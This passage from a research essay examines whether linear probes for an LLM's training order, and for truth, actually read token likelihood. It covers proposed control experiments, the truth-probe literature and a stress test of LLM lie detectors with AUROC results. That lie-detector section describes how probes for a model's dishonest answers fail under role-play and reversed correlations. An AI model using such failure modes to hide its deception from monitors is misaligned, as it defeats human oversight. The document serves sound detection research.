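These results count against some simple explanations, such as a difference in vector length. Average length differed most at the last token, by 0.64 standard deviations, which would give an accuracy of about 62% on its own, assuming normal distributions. At another position the average lengths were identical, yet the probe still reached about 70% accuracy.

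The abstract also lists losses among the things that do not seem to explain the effect. The abstract for the *Fresh in memory* presentation at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, repeats this and gives the same accuracy figures. In a September 2025 thread about *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov wrote more cautiously that simple statistics "couldn't fully explain the effect".

The seven logit statistics cannot rule out loss, because they measure output confidence, which does not depend on the token that came next. Only the likelihoods of earlier tokens address Drori's suggestion. The appendix lists them as "previous token likelihoods" without giving a formula. If this means the likelihood of each alias token, the balancing included the right quantity, but if it means only the likelihood of the token just read, at the end of the question that token is the same in every prompt. An average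 of raw probabilities would also miss most of the difference, because a change from 0.0001 to 0.01 in one alias token's probability barely affects an average that includes several probabilities near 1.

Another weakness is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced only the data used to fit the probes and tested all the probes on the same held-out set. Even a small imbalance left inside the bins can then hide the confound.

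Suppose loss runs from 0 to 10 and a probe reads only loss. As loss rises, early aliases become steadily more common and late aliases steadily rarer, so that 75% of early aliases lie above 5 and 75% of late ones lie below it. A probe that labels everything above 5 "early" and everything else "late" is 75% accurate. Suppose the fitting data are then balanced using two bins, split at 5, so that each bin has equal numbers of early and late aliases. The same rule is only 50% accurate on the balanced data. But within each bin, early aliases still have an average loss about 1.1 higher than late ones, so logistic regression still learns that high loss means "early". By symmetry, it still puts the dividing line at 5, and it scores 75% on the original test set, the same as without balancing.

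Real activations are noisier than those in the example, so a small leftover difference may be too weak for the probe to find. Narrower bins also shrink the difference, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried between 5 and 75 bins per statistic. But six statistics with 15 bins each make 11.4 million combinations for 12,800 aliases, so narrow bins leave little data. Balancing the test set as well would solve the problem, since the probe in the example would then score 50%.

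Balancing earlier tokens had almost no effect, which is still some evidence against loss as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule out that explanation, because we don't know whether Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched the log-probability of the alias tokens themselves. They also balanced each group of statistics separately, and did not repeat the balancing on the six-stage model that produced the 90% and 63% figures.

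### An experiment to decide between loss and recency

The first step would be to measure the log-probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each of the three alias tokens in the test question. Some random strings are easier to predict than others, so one would subtract the log-probability from the original Llama-3.2-1B, much as Kuditipudi and colleagues subtract that of a reference model. These measurements would be enough to test whether the line tracks loss. Training again on the second group sometimes reversed the order of other groups along the line. If the line does track loss, the order of those groups' average losses should reverse in the same runs.

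The next step is to fit a classifier on only these three numbers. If it separates the first group from the last with 60% accuracy, the loss on the alias cannot account for a probe that reaches 90%. If it also reaches 90%, loss would be enough to explain the probe's accuracy, though the probe might still be using something else.

To test whether loss explains the probe's accuracy, one could pair each early alias with a late one that has nearly the same log-probability on all three tokens, then fit and test the probe only on these pairs. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the original probe had relied on loss. There may be few pairs, because if loss separates two equally sized groups with 90% accuracy, their distributions overlap by only 20%. With about 2,600 aliases per group, that leaves at most about 500 pairs. More aliases would be easy to make, since they are random strings.

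Accuracy well above 50% would be harder to interpret, because a log-probability from one question is a noisy measure of the model's familiarity with an alias. Suppose familiarity averages 0 for early aliases and 2 for late ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the measurement adds noise of the same size. An early and a late alias that both measure 1 then have expected familiarities of 0.5 and 1.5. Matching on the measurement has removed only half of the original difference, and a probe could use the other half. Averaging the measurement over the study's four test questions would reduce the remaining difference from 1 to 0.4, if the noise is independent across questions.

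A stronger test would make the loss lower on the first group's aliases than on the last group's. One could train on the first group for 30 epochs and the last for three, then check that the losses differ in this way. One could then apply a probe fitted on an ordinary run without refitting it, which should be possible because the directions from different runs are similar. If the probe labels the first group "late", its labels reflect loss or the amount of training rather than recency. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect a difference this large to reverse the order of the groups, but they did not run the experiment.

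One would then adjust the number of epochs until both groups' aliases had the same distribution of log-probabilities, and fit a new probe. If the new probe still separated the groups, the activations would contain information about the groups' training history beyond the loss on the alias. That information could be about recency or the number of epochs, so a second run should reverse which group gets more training.

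Drori's probe could directly test the remaining premise, that the loss record is readable on these prompts. One would fit a backward-looking probe for log-probability on ordinary text, then apply it at the end of each alias. If it separated early from late aliases almost as well as the probe for training order does, without being trained on training-order labels, that would strongly support the loss explanation.

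### Likelihood in truth probes

Researchers have studied the same difficulty for longer in probes that classify statements as true or false. A model trained mostly on accurate text will usually give "The city of Paris is in France" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "Japan", so a probe could separate true from false statements by reading their likelihood. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model learns to represent truth because doing so lowers its loss on later tokens, which suggests that truth and likelihood will be hard to disentangle.

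Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability in LLaMA-2-70B. It was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Adding "not" to the statements made the correlations negative, at −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country was "France", which makes the statement false.

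They also trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes classified the Spanish translations accurately, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were less likely. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised much better. The models therefore linearly represented something about truth that likelihood alone did not capture.

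Changing the activations did not separate truth from likelihood as clearly. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each probe's direction while the model judged Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the likelihood direction scored 0.70, close to the 0.77 scored by a direction from city statements. They suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output, but not whether it represents truth or likelihood when the two go together in the test data.

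The problem persists in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which lists among its limitations that its truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief, especially on plausible falsehoods that people once believed. The paper found that the direction separating these falsehoods from others was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, but as with the probes for correct answers, this is only weak evidence that the signals are separate.

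von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made false answers more likely than true ones by showing Llama 3.3 70B a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them. They ran ten probes on this test and on two others that reverse a different correlation, including one in which only the wrong answer follows the formatting instructions. A separate role-play test puts true and false answers after the same instruction to act as, for example, a flat-earther. The table gives the AUROC of four of the probes.

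| What the probe learned from | Likelihood reversed | Instruction-following reversed | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 0.069 | 0.824 |
| True and false statements, with and without "not" | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus questions where the instruction demands the wrong answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

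Including negated statements seems to have protected the third probe from the likelihood confound, but that probe failed when following instructions conflicted with telling the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fourth probe to fix this. Its training included extra questions on which the model gives the false answer more than 99% of the probability it divides between the two options. That training makes its perfect scores on the reversed tests unsurprising, so the role-play result is more informative.

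Passing the reversed tests does not guarantee a good probe either. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three reversed tests, yet its AUROC in the role-play test was 0.171. It must have depended on another property that none of the three tests reversed.

### Checking a probe whose labels correlate with likelihood

The same checks work for training order, truth and any other label that may correlate with how predictable the text is.

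1. Record the log-probability of every token the probe's position can draw on, using the model under study. Keep the values for separate tokens, because an average can hide a difference in one of them.
2. Fit a classifier to these values alone. Its held-out score is the baseline that the probe has to beat.
3. Match the two classes on the values in both the fitting and the test data, and compare the result with a probe fitted on an equally small random sample.
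4. Test the original probe, without refitting, on examples where the correlation between label and likelihood is reversed. A score below chance means that the probe is following likelihood or something closely tied to it.
5. If the probe fails, add such examples to the fitting data and test the new probe on a different kind of reversal.

The fourth step is easy for a truth probe, since adding "not" to a sentence is often enough. For a training-order probe, it requires fine-tuning a new model, but this is a small experiment because the model has 1.2 billion parameters and the question-and-answer texts are short.
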